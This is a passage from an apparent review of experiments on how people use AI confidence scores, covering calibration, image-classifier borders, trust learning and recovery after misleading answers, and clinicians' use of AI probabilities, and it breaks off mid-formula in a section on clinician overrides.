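Fregosi and colleagues call the matching ratings calibrated and the mismatched ones miscalibrated. But calibration usually describes a set of answers, not a single one. If nine out of ten answers scored 90% are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the case-by-case definition would count the tenth as miscalibrated. To avoid such cases entirely, an AI would have to report high confidence only when it is right, which amounts to perfect discrimination.

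The rating thus separates right answers from wrong ones without error in the eight matching puzzles and is exactly backwards in the seven mismatched ones. The 18-point difference compares the best possible confidence score with the worst. It does not estimate what a developer would gain from recalibrating a model, because recalibration keeps the scores in the same order.

The definition also means that the effect of "calibration" in this experiment is the effect of high and low ratings, sorted by whether the AI was right. The percentages below are approximate, because Fregosi and colleagues report odds:

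| AI's answer | Rating | Classified as | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Calibrated | A little over 60% of those who had been wrong took the correct answer |
| Correct | Low | Miscalibrated | About 15% of those who had been wrong took the correct answer |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | About 30% of those who had been right gave up their answer |
| Wrong | Low | Calibrated | About 13% of those who had been right gave up their answer |

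People took advice more readily when its rating was high, whether the advice was good or bad. The rating had a larger effect on correct advice, which people accepted three-quarters less often when the rating was low. Most of the harm from mismatched ratings therefore came from underreliance. Underreliance could greatly reduce participants' accuracy because most of their first answers were wrong. If they were as good at the puzzles as the people in the pilot, copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy by about 24 points.

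People could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. At the same high rating, they were about twice as likely to switch to a correct answer as to abandon one. Seeing a correct answer may have helped some of them recognize the solution.

Across all the puzzles, the ratings were almost useless because nearly as many contradicted the answer as matched it. Participants had no way of knowing this and followed the ratings. They found the AI's help slightly more useful on the matching puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people sensed the inconsistency. The difference between high and low ratings was five times as large (2.48 against 1.87), so their usefulness scores depended far more on how sure the AI seemed than on whether its confidence was justified.

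Every participant saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and the same rating for each. This weakens the comparison between the 20-point and 2-point gains, because they come from different puzzles, and it may have been easier to see that the AI was right in some than in others. People gave up correct answers less often when wrong advice had a medium rating than when it had a low one. A medium rating should be more persuasive, so this result suggests that the puzzles did differ. The narrow confidence intervals reflect the large number of participants but not the small number of puzzles. Varying each puzzle's rating between participants would have separated the effect of the rating from the effect of the puzzle.

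Everyone saw a rating with every answer, so the 20 points also include any gain from the advice alone. Fregosi and colleagues use their findings to caution against deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence to make people follow it. The experiment partly supports this warning, because high ratings made wrong answers more persuasive, but it did not test scores that were exaggerated but still ranked the answers in the same order.

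### A classifier that is always confident

The clearest test of an uninformative score comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) assigned 130 people to one of two image classifiers. One gave high confidence scores both when it was right and when it was wrong. The other's scores, which the researchers call calibrated, matched its accuracy more closely.

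*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, describes a task in which participants had 15 seconds in each of ten rounds to check 15 pictures that a classifier had labeled as cats or dogs. A green border meant the classifier was at least 80% confident, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. On average, three of the 15 labels were wrong. Participants started with a bonus of $10 and lost 25 cents for every label still wrong at the end of a round.

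The classifier was right on about 80% of the pictures, so a green border on all of them would be roughly true on average. But like the constant score in the first section, it would not show which three labels were wrong.

People with the calibrated classifier corrected the labels more successfully. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, summarize another comparison of the two kinds of classifier. Performance was again better with the calibrated one, decisions were faster, and participants gave higher ratings of how well the classifier worked.

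The participants' written answers help explain the advantage. Meyers and colleagues sorted all 130 people's comments by theme without knowing which classifier each person had used. People with the calibrated classifier mentioned using the colored borders two to three times as often as people with the always-confident one. They also said four to five times as often that the classifier was accurate when it was confident. One participant estimated that the green labels were right about 95% of the time and the yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time. Another had been losing money until deciding to look only at the yellow borders.

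People with the always-confident classifier were about twice as likely to describe checking every picture by hand, and about twice as likely to express distrust. The comments are weaker evidence than the performance results, because Meyers and colleagues counted themes without testing the differences for significance, and one talkative person could add to several counts. But the pattern is plausible, because a user with one second per picture can't check all of them carefully, while a user who looks mainly at three yellow borders has about five seconds for each. The score helps by directing scarce attention, as it probably did for the pilots with the icing aid.

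People would also have to check every picture if there were no borders, so the always-confident classifier is the nearest thing in these experiments to a no-score group. The result therefore suggests that a good score would beat no score in this task. The comparison is imperfect because the green borders may have reassured some people and made them less careful. If so, the always-confident classifier would be worse than one without borders, and part of the difference between the good and bad scores would come from harm done by the bad one. Participants' distrust suggests that the borders didn't reassure them much, but only a group without borders could show whether this is right.

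A smaller experiment from the same laboratory varied confidence and accuracy separately. Each of 23 people completed five rounds with each of four classifiers, this time with 18 seconds per round. Two classifiers labeled 14 of 15 pictures correctly, and the other two labeled 10 correctly. At each level of accuracy, one classifier put yellow borders on five pictures and the other on only one.

| Correct labels | Yellow borders | Consequence | Performance |
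|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 15 | 1 | The number of warnings matches the number of errors | High |
| 14 of 15 | 5 | At least four needless warnings | Not significantly different from the row above |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | The number of warnings matches the number of errors | Somewhat lower than in the top row |
| 10 of 15 | 1 | At least four errors with a green border | Lowest of all |

With the less accurate classifiers, performance was clearly worse when most of the errors had green borders (p = .001), but needless warnings did no detectable harm. With the city photographs, by contrast, scores that were too low reduced accuracy as much as scores that were too high. This is probably because anyone can recognize a cat, so a person who sees a needless yellow border glances at the image again and leaves the correct label alone. A person who is unsure whether a street is in Chicago can't settle the question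 by looking again, so a needlessly low score can lead them to reject a correct answer.

The results for speed are less clear. People took longest to deal with wrong labels when the classifier was inaccurate but confident, though they were not significantly faster with the equally inaccurate classifier that put yellow borders on five pictures. With only 23 participants, the experiment had too little power to detect small differences in time.

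A programming mistake also affected the combination that did worst. In one round with the inaccurate but confident classifier, the software treated two wrong labels as correct and penalized people who changed them. People made few mistakes overall, so these two mis-scored pictures could account for a noticeable part of the difference. Participants kept an average of $17.35 out of a possible $20, which corresponds to about 11 wrong labels in 300.

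Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) found further support for this in *Are you sure about that?*, where each participant again worked with classifiers of varying confidence and accuracy. In most comparisons, people trusted the inaccurate but confident classifier less, performed worse with it and took longer to decide. Their distrust did not let them make up for its errors, since distrust can make a user more careful but does not identify which cases to check.

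People do not fix every error even when the warnings are perfect. In Harris and colleagues' experiment with another 130 people, the classifier mislabeled five of 15 pictures in every round and put a yellow border on exactly those five. Participants kept an average of $3.30 from a possible $5, so almost seven of the 75 pictures still had the wrong label, although the borders had marked all 25 errors. The time limit probably explains some of this, since participants had only 18 seconds to correct five labels from drop-down menus, or less than four seconds for each.

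The kind of error also mattered. Half of the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, which the classifier had learned to recognize, and the other half saw them on squirrels and other small animals, which it had not. The second group reported a better understanding of how the classifier worked, presumably because they could see why it was unsure. They also decided faster but corrected fewer of the errors. The scores were equally informative for both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to rely on the classifier or their opinion of its performance.

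## Experiments on learning to correct a misleading score

Most participants in the distortion experiments saw few outcomes or none, so they could hardly compare the scores with results. In regular work, people might use the same AI hundreds of times and find out afterwards when it was wrong. They could then learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and correct for the difference. Two experiments gave people this chance by showing the outcome after every case. In one, people learned to correct overconfident and underconfident scores within 50 trials. In the other, five misleading answers made people more cautious for the rest of the session.

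### Working out what a score is worth

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, learned immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned one cent if it was.

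The colors always had equal numbers of dots, so looking at the dots didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who gave the same judgment in every trial would also have been right half the time. Participants could do better only by using the score, and nobody had told them how accurate the AI was or what its scores meant.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of score. All four separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge could reach 97% accuracy. In the table, "accuracy at face value" is the accuracy a person would get by judging the AI right whenever its score is above 50%. This figure follows from the distributions the researchers used.

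| Scores | Typical score when the AI is right | Typical score when it is wrong | Accuracy at face value | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 97% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 3% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as people with standard ones. Those with overconfident scores at first accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers as right. In the last ten trials they accepted only 19%, while still recognizing 92% of its right answers.

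Participants learned more than how to correct the distortion. Accuracy rose by 24 points even with the standard scores, which needed no correction, presumably because participants discovered that the score was a better guide than anything they had seen in the dots. Accuracy rose by 32 points with overconfident scores and 26 with underconfident ones, so much of that improvement probably came from learning to use the score at all.

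### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain the results with a model of what each person believes about the score. If c is the AI's confidence score and v is the chance that the person gives it of being right, then

log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w × log( c / (1 − c) )

This is a straight line in log odds. The intercept, b, is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every score. The slope, w, is the person's sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Someone with w = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative w treats high scores as a bad sign.

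After each trial, the person compares the outcome with their expectation. The outcome, g, is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is δ = g − v. Both parts of the line then move in proportion to the error:

new b = b + α(b) × δ

new w = w + α(w) × δ × log( c / (1 − c) )

The two α values are learning rates, which set how much the person adjusts after an error. The rates can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. An outcome at a confidence score of 50% changes baseline trust but not sensitivity, because the log odds of 50% are zero.

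For example, suppose the AI shows a score of 70% and is wrong. The log odds of 70% are 0.85, so with the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the line gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18, or a perceived accuracy of 77%. The prediction error is 0 − 0.77 = −0.77. In the overconfident condition, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.77, to 0.25, and sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85, to 0.66.

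If the AI is then right with a score of 90%, this outcome mainly raises sensitivity, because the rates after a right answer were 0.29 and 0.55.

| | b | w | Perceived accuracy at 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.69 | 65% | 77% | 89% |
| After a wrong answer with a score of 70% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 56% | 69% | 84% |
| After a right answer with a score of 90% | 0.29 | 0.85 | 57% | 73% | 90% |

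After two trials, the person trusts high scores as much as before and lower ones less, which is the right correction for an overconfident AI. Over 50 trials, baseline trust in this condition fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to nearly 3. With those values, a person starts to believe the AI at a score of roughly 66%, up from about 30% at the start. The best cut-off lay between 70% and 80%, so people had made most of the necessary correction.

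Sensitivity rose just as much with the standard scores, because these were not calibrated either. An answer with a standard score of 60% was right about 96% of the time, so people were correct to put its chance of being right above 60%.

With reversed scores, average sensitivity fell from 0.59 to −1.2, but this average combines two very different groups. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right in 60% or less of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Of the people with reversed scores, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to read the scale in reverse. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped following the misleading score but were not using it in reverse either.

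The 44% figure is rough because, over only 20 trials, someone whose true accuracy is 70% would score 60% or less about 23% of the time. In the model, the failures result from slow learning. The learning rate for sensitivity after wrong answers is 0.015 for those who failed and 0.50 for learners. These rates describe the difference more than they explain it, because the researchers estimated them from the same judgments they used to divide the groups.

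### A betting game with a few misleading answers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when confidence scores are mostly helpful but briefly go wrong. They had 297 people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Each of the 60 questions had a fictional premise, so nobody could know or look up the answer. Participants saw the system's answer and its confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the answer was right and won or lost the bet.

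On ordinary questions, the system was right 70% of the time. Its scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so someone who believed every answer scored above 45% and rejected the rest would be correct about 91% of the time. The researchers call these scores calibrated, but they were not strictly calibrated, because an answer with a score of 60% was always right.

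A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary questions. Two other groups saw ten ordinary questions, five misleading ones and then 45 more ordinary ones. In the first of these groups, with 30 people, the answers to the misleading questions were wrong but had confidence scores between 70% and 100%. In the second, with 40 people, the answers were right but had scores between 10% and 40%.

People who saw the confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group (p < .0001). They were correct about the system 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group (p = .03). In an analysis of each person's bets over time, bets fell by 1.4 cents after the misleading answers. Right answers with low scores also reduced bets, but by less.

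Earnings differed little between the two kinds of error. After the misleading questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, people who had seen right answers with low scores earned 4.2 cents, and people who had seen wrong answers with high scores earned 4.0 cents.

The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. In the next table, the bets and judgments come from the last 20 questions, long after the misleading ones, while the earnings are counted from question 19 onward.

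| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Correct judgments | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little. A larger number of misleading answers generally led to lower earnings, while the drop in bets leveled off after about five.

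By the end, people in the group with five misleading answers had nearly recovered their ability to tell when the system was right, at 90% against 92%, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Expected winnings are the bet multiplied by the difference between the chances of being right and wrong. By that formula, smaller bets explain more than four-fifths of the group's losses in the last 20 questions.

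People also became more cautious about questions on which they had never been misled. In two further groups of 31 people, the game mixed trivia with mathematics, and only one of the two subjects had confidently wrong answers. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Why trust was slow to return

The players had some reason to stay cautious. Before the misleading questions, every answer with a score above 55% had been right. Then five answers in a row with scores of at least 70% were wrong, and nobody told the players when the problem was over. Only about a quarter of ordinary questions had a score that high, so in the remaining 45 questions the players saw about 12 answers from which they could learn whether high scores were reliable again.

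The learning rule from the dot task gives an idea of how much of the caution this explains. With the starting values and learning rates used above, five wrong answers with a score of 85% reduce perceived accuracy at that score from 86% to 43%. Four right answers with scores of 65% then bring it back to 84%. By this estimate, beliefs about the score could recover within a few questions, though the rates come from another task and the numbers are only an illustration. Judgments in the betting game did largely recover, so the persistently low bets are harder to explain as a belief about accuracy.

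People may need more evidence to regain trust than to lose it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several studies in which an automated system's failures affected trust much more strongly than its successes. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), Martell, Baweja and Dreslin showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Participants' trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were, a split like the one between judgments and bets.

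Participants in that study received one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or some feedback and control. Trust recovered equally slowly with all three. Confidence scores were not clearly better than the other two remedies, but the study doesn't show whether they helped, because every participant received a remedy.

Trust sometimes recovers quickly. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell after an occasional error but soon returned, and only an early error made people follow the advice less. An isolated mistake by an otherwise good adviser is easier to dismiss as bad luck than five confident mistakes in a row.

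A reason to believe that the fault has been fixed may also help people regain trust. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to check an AI's labels for shapes or animals. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. The return to accuracy alone restored only part of people's trust. When a message announced that the model had been updated, trust rose above its original level, although the AI was no more accurate than for people who saw no message. Such a message could therefore restore trust in a system that still has the fault.

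### Constant and temporary distortions

The dot task and the betting game both gave people immediate feedback and highly informative scores, and in both, people had no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer. These shared features cannot easily explain why the results look so different.

The timing of the distortion probably explains why the results of the two tasks differed. In the dot task, the scores were wrong in the same way throughout, so a single correction worked for every trial. In the betting game, a high score indicated a right answer for ten questions, a wrong answer for the next five, and a right answer again for the following 45. No fixed correction fits that sequence. Someone who learned quickly from the five misleading scores would apply the wrong rule to the next question, so the fast learning that helped in the dot task could do harm in the betting game.

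The kind of error also differed between the dot task and the betting game. In the dot task, even the overconfident AI almost never gave a wrong answer a high score. Its wrong answers typically had scores of about 50%, and only about 1% of them had scores of 80% or more. Participants learned to distrust middling scores and could keep trusting high ones. In the betting game, the misleading scores were at least as high as any the players had seen.

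The experiments also used different measures. Li and Steyvers recorded only whether people judged the AI right or wrong, and such judgments recovered fairly well in the betting game too. If participants in the dot task had placed bets, they might also have bet less after a run of errors.

### Why ordinary scores are harder to learn

The two experiments' shared features made learning easier than it would usually be. In the dot task, answers with an overconfident score of 60% were right only about 1% of the time, so two or three examples were enough to reveal the pattern. A more typical distortion would be a score of 80% on answers that are right 70% of the time. A user would need to see more than 80 answers with that score before the ten-point gap reached two standard errors, and a similar number for each other score if the distortion varied between scores.

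Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested a smaller distortion with advisers that participants believed to be human. Sixty people watched pairs of advisers answer 120 questions and saw the correct answer each time. Every 30 questions, they also saw a summary of each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without feedback, choosing between the advisers' answers whenever the two disagreed.

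In one pair, the advisers were equally accurate, but one understated its confidence. The best rule was to choose the underconfident adviser unless the other was at least 15 points more confident. Participants instead favored the calibrated adviser, even when it was about four points less confident. When a pair included an overconfident adviser, participants made no consistent correction.

Participants did learn which adviser was more accurate. When two advisers had the same average confidence but different accuracy, people favored the better one by about 13 points, close to the ideal of 15. They evidently learned how often each adviser was right, but not how far to adjust each one's confidence. Their task was also harder than the dot task, in which participants followed only one AI and had to judge each of its answers before learning the outcome.

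Most people who use an AI at work also form their own opinion of each case. This could speed up learning, because they can recognize some of the AI's errors without waiting for an outcome. It could also slow learning if they attend mainly to whether their own final decision was correct. Li and Steyvers list the lack of independent judgments as a limitation of their experiment, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

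### When outcomes arrive late or never

People who don't see outcomes have much less to learn from. In the city-photograph experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who received no feedback did not notice that the scores were ten points off. Without feedback, people can even fail to notice that an AI is always wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the assistant argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. It then argued for a wrong answer to the fifth, which the student had confidently answered correctly.

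| Students who adopted the final wrong answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, but without feedback the assistant's record made no significant difference. There were no confidence scores, so the experiment tests only whether people can learn how accurate an AI is overall. Learning how accuracy varies with a score should be harder still. On the other hand, the questions were so difficult that students got about half of them wrong on their own, which made it hard for them to notice the assistant's errors.

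People who know more about the task can use their own judgment in place of outcomes. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people in a perceptual task could learn which advisers were accurate and well calibrated even without feedback. This works because advisers who agree with a person's confident answers are usually right, provided the person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

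When that condition fails, the method is misleading. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, gave 301 people one of three AIs for predicting the results of speed dates. All three were right on 70% of the first 20 dates, which the researchers had chosen because people tend to be sure about them. The AIs differed only in whether they agreed with the majority of people 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Without feedback, people given the AI that agreed most later switched to its predictions more often than people given the AI that agreed least (d = 0.49), even though it was no more accurate. People who judge an AI this way mark it down for being right where they are confidently wrong, which is when its advice is most valuable.

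Before the final part of a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the AI had been on the first 20 dates. After that, the AI's earlier agreement with participants no longer had much effect. An overall accuracy figure can therefore replace a misleading impression of the AI.

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning the outcome. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how that student would have done. Selective reliance can cause the same problem. Suppose an AI recommends approving loans, and a lender follows the recommendation when the confidence score is high but refuses the loan when it is low. The lender will learn whether the high scores were justified, because those borrowers either repay or default, but won't learn whether the low scores were too low, because it never makes those loans.

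When outcomes are eventually known but slow to arrive, an organization could have staff practice on old cases with known results, which would give them the immediate feedback that Li and Steyvers' participants had. It would need enough cases at each level of the score, and the practice would help only while the AI's errors stayed the same. Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session, so it is unknown whether a correction learned in practice would last a month.

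## Studies with clinicians and in clinical use

Clinicians have years of practice and often know things about a patient that the AI does not, so a per-case confidence score should be more useful to them than to an online participant guessing a stranger's income. When the AI is unsure, a doctor can go back to the patient's history, much as the pilots in the flight simulator could check other information. Experiments with clinicians show little sign of this advantage so far, but most compare an AI's help with no help, so they do not isolate the effect of the score.

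### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray, so it lacked the history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

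These probabilities also serve as confidence scores, since confidence is high near 0% or 100% and low near 50%. Before starting, all the radiologists read about the AI's overall performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. No group saw the AI's answers without probabilities, so the experiment compares having the AI's probabilities with having no AI prediction.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's estimate would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's probability did not.

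Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. If complementary knowledge makes scores more useful, the AI should have helped more when radiologists also had the history, but there was no significant sign of this.

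### When the AI was sure and when it was unsure

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, seeing that figure made radiologists more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, radiologists were less accurate than they were without the AI. The AI rarely gave probabilities above 80%, so there is little evidence on cases where it rated a condition as very likely.

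The AI's predictions helped the radiologists when they were unsure, and did harm when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

An unsure prediction ought to be harmless, because the reader can ignore it. To find out why it wasn't, the researchers fitted a model of how each radiologist combined the two judgments:

log odds of final estimate = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds of own estimate)

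An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what the reader already knows. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own can explain the harm, but giving the AI too little weight cannot, because a small move in the right direction still brings an estimate closer to the ideal. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence for the condition, with a strength in log odds of −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. With the fitted weights, the radiologist moves up from 50% to 59%. But the radiologist's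 50% already reflects the X-ray, so the AI's lower estimate from the same X-ray is usually a reason to move down. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

The researchers also grouped the assessments by how ignoring the overlap would change the estimate. In 25% of them, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In 22.5%, it would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. In the remaining 52%, it would move the estimate in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 3.2 points. These effects almost cancel out overall.

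Even if radiologists find probabilities hard to use, that is unlikely to be the only reason they give the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists' data with results from its own experiment, which used qualitative AI recommendations, and reports that participants gave the AI's advice too little weight in both.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which experience did not reliably predict who improved, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy improved more.

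### Different displays for skin lesions

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of presenting an AI's output. The 302 participants came from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of help.

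| Help | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| The AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement |
| The share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

The 13-point gain may have come partly from seeing the AI's diagnosis, which the seven probabilities revealed and the malignancy figure did not. A doctor who reads that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant still doesn't know whether the AI considers it a melanoma or another skin cancer. Testing a display with only the AI's top diagnosis would have shown how much of the gain came from the probabilities. *Who Goes First?* (2022) also doesn't separate the effect of the confidence scores from that of the AI's answers. Its radiologists saw both the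 AI's likelihood for each of 33 findings and a flag that marked the finding as present or absent.

Participants seemed to use the probabilities. They changed their diagnosis more often when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. This evidence is not conclusive, because a large difference is also more likely on images where the AI's answer is easy to recognize.

The researchers inferred participants' confidence from how fast they answered. When the AI disagreed with experts, they changed their answers 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% of the time if they were not. The AI's help improved experts' accuracy by 13.4 points when they were unsure and made no difference when they were confident. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their own answers even when they were confident.

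Misleading probabilities affected participants in every experience group. In a test with 155 people, the researchers rearranged the AI's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. The median result changed from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3.

### Dermatologists with an uninformative score

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 223 dermatologists both an AI's overall accuracy, about 80%, and its score for each case. The dermatologists rated 24 lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

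The researchers placed each AI rating at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale. The AI therefore always appeared 75% to 85% sure, whether it was right or wrong. Like the constant score in the first section, these confidence levels were right on average but did not indicate which ratings were more likely to be correct.

The dermatologists were right in 63.9% of cases alone and 64.9% with the AI. Following the AI every time would have given 79%.

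| First answer and AI's advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, correct advice | 1,384 | Changed to a correct answer in 10% |
| Correct answer, wrong advice | 569 | Changed to a wrong answer in 14% |

By this count the dermatologists were not selective at all, but the count is strict. Ratings between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after correct advice still counted as wrong. A finer measure, how far they moved towards the AI's advice, was slightly higher when the advice was correct.

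The dermatologists in this experiment started from almost the same accuracy as Tschandl and colleagues' participants but gained one point instead of 13. The uninformative score could explain part of the difference. But the malignancy probability in the earlier study was informative and did not help either, and the studies also differed in their tasks and their participants' experience. Küper and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the scores had any effect, because it had no group that saw the 80% figure and the AI's answers without the scores.

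### High and low scores in breast-cancer diagnosis

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* comes closer to isolating the effect of the confidence score. In its experiment, 28 clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with an AI that was 81% accurate. About 60% of the clinicians were radiologists, and most of the others were oncologists or other specialists in breast-cancer care.

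All participants completed five stages of ten images each, in the same order. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, and then also saw its probability for each possible diagnosis. The last two stages added the tumor's location in the image. After each AI diagnosis, participants rated their trust and agreement, and those who disagreed gave their own diagnosis. The researchers compared images with a top probability below 90%, images with a top probability of at least 90%, and images from the stage without probabilities.

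| Outcome | No score | Change with a score below 90% | Change with a score of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = .023) | +0.10 (p = .17) |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = .005) | +0.11 (p = .12) |
| Correct diagnoses | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = .675) | −1.5 points (p = .020) |
| Time per image, in the paper's units | 0.26 | +0.13 (p = .009) | −0.01 (p = .82) |

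The table gives little support to the paper's abstract, apart from the caution with low scores described earlier. The abstract says that high scores "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance, but the increase in trust was not significant.

The evidence for overreliance is a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high confidence scores, but this result is doubtful. In the table, it is statistically significant, while a fall almost six times as large with low scores is not. Both results could be right only if the estimate for low scores were about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores, but the two are about equally precise for the other three outcomes. Swapping the two p-values, or the two accuracy figures, would make the precision equal here too. The table therefore probably contains a mix-up, and it is unclear whether accuracy really fell with high scores or with low ones.

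Even a correct table would not show that the scores caused these changes. As in the loan study, people may have been responding to how difficult the cases were. The stage without scores always came before the stages with them, so practice, fatigue and the extra information about location could also have affected the comparison. Showing the same images with scores to some clinicians and without scores to others would have avoided both problems.

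### Overrides that no clinician made

Some reports of success in medicine are based on how often clinicians override the AI. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective analysis in which no clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses. It reports that a new scoring framework reduced clinician overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and that the rate was 1.7% where the AI's confidence was between 90% and 99%.

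The researchers used the records of 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital that admitted the patients between 2001 and 2012. A language model proposed a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then gave the diagnosis a score:

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity to the recorded diagnosis + w₃ × length

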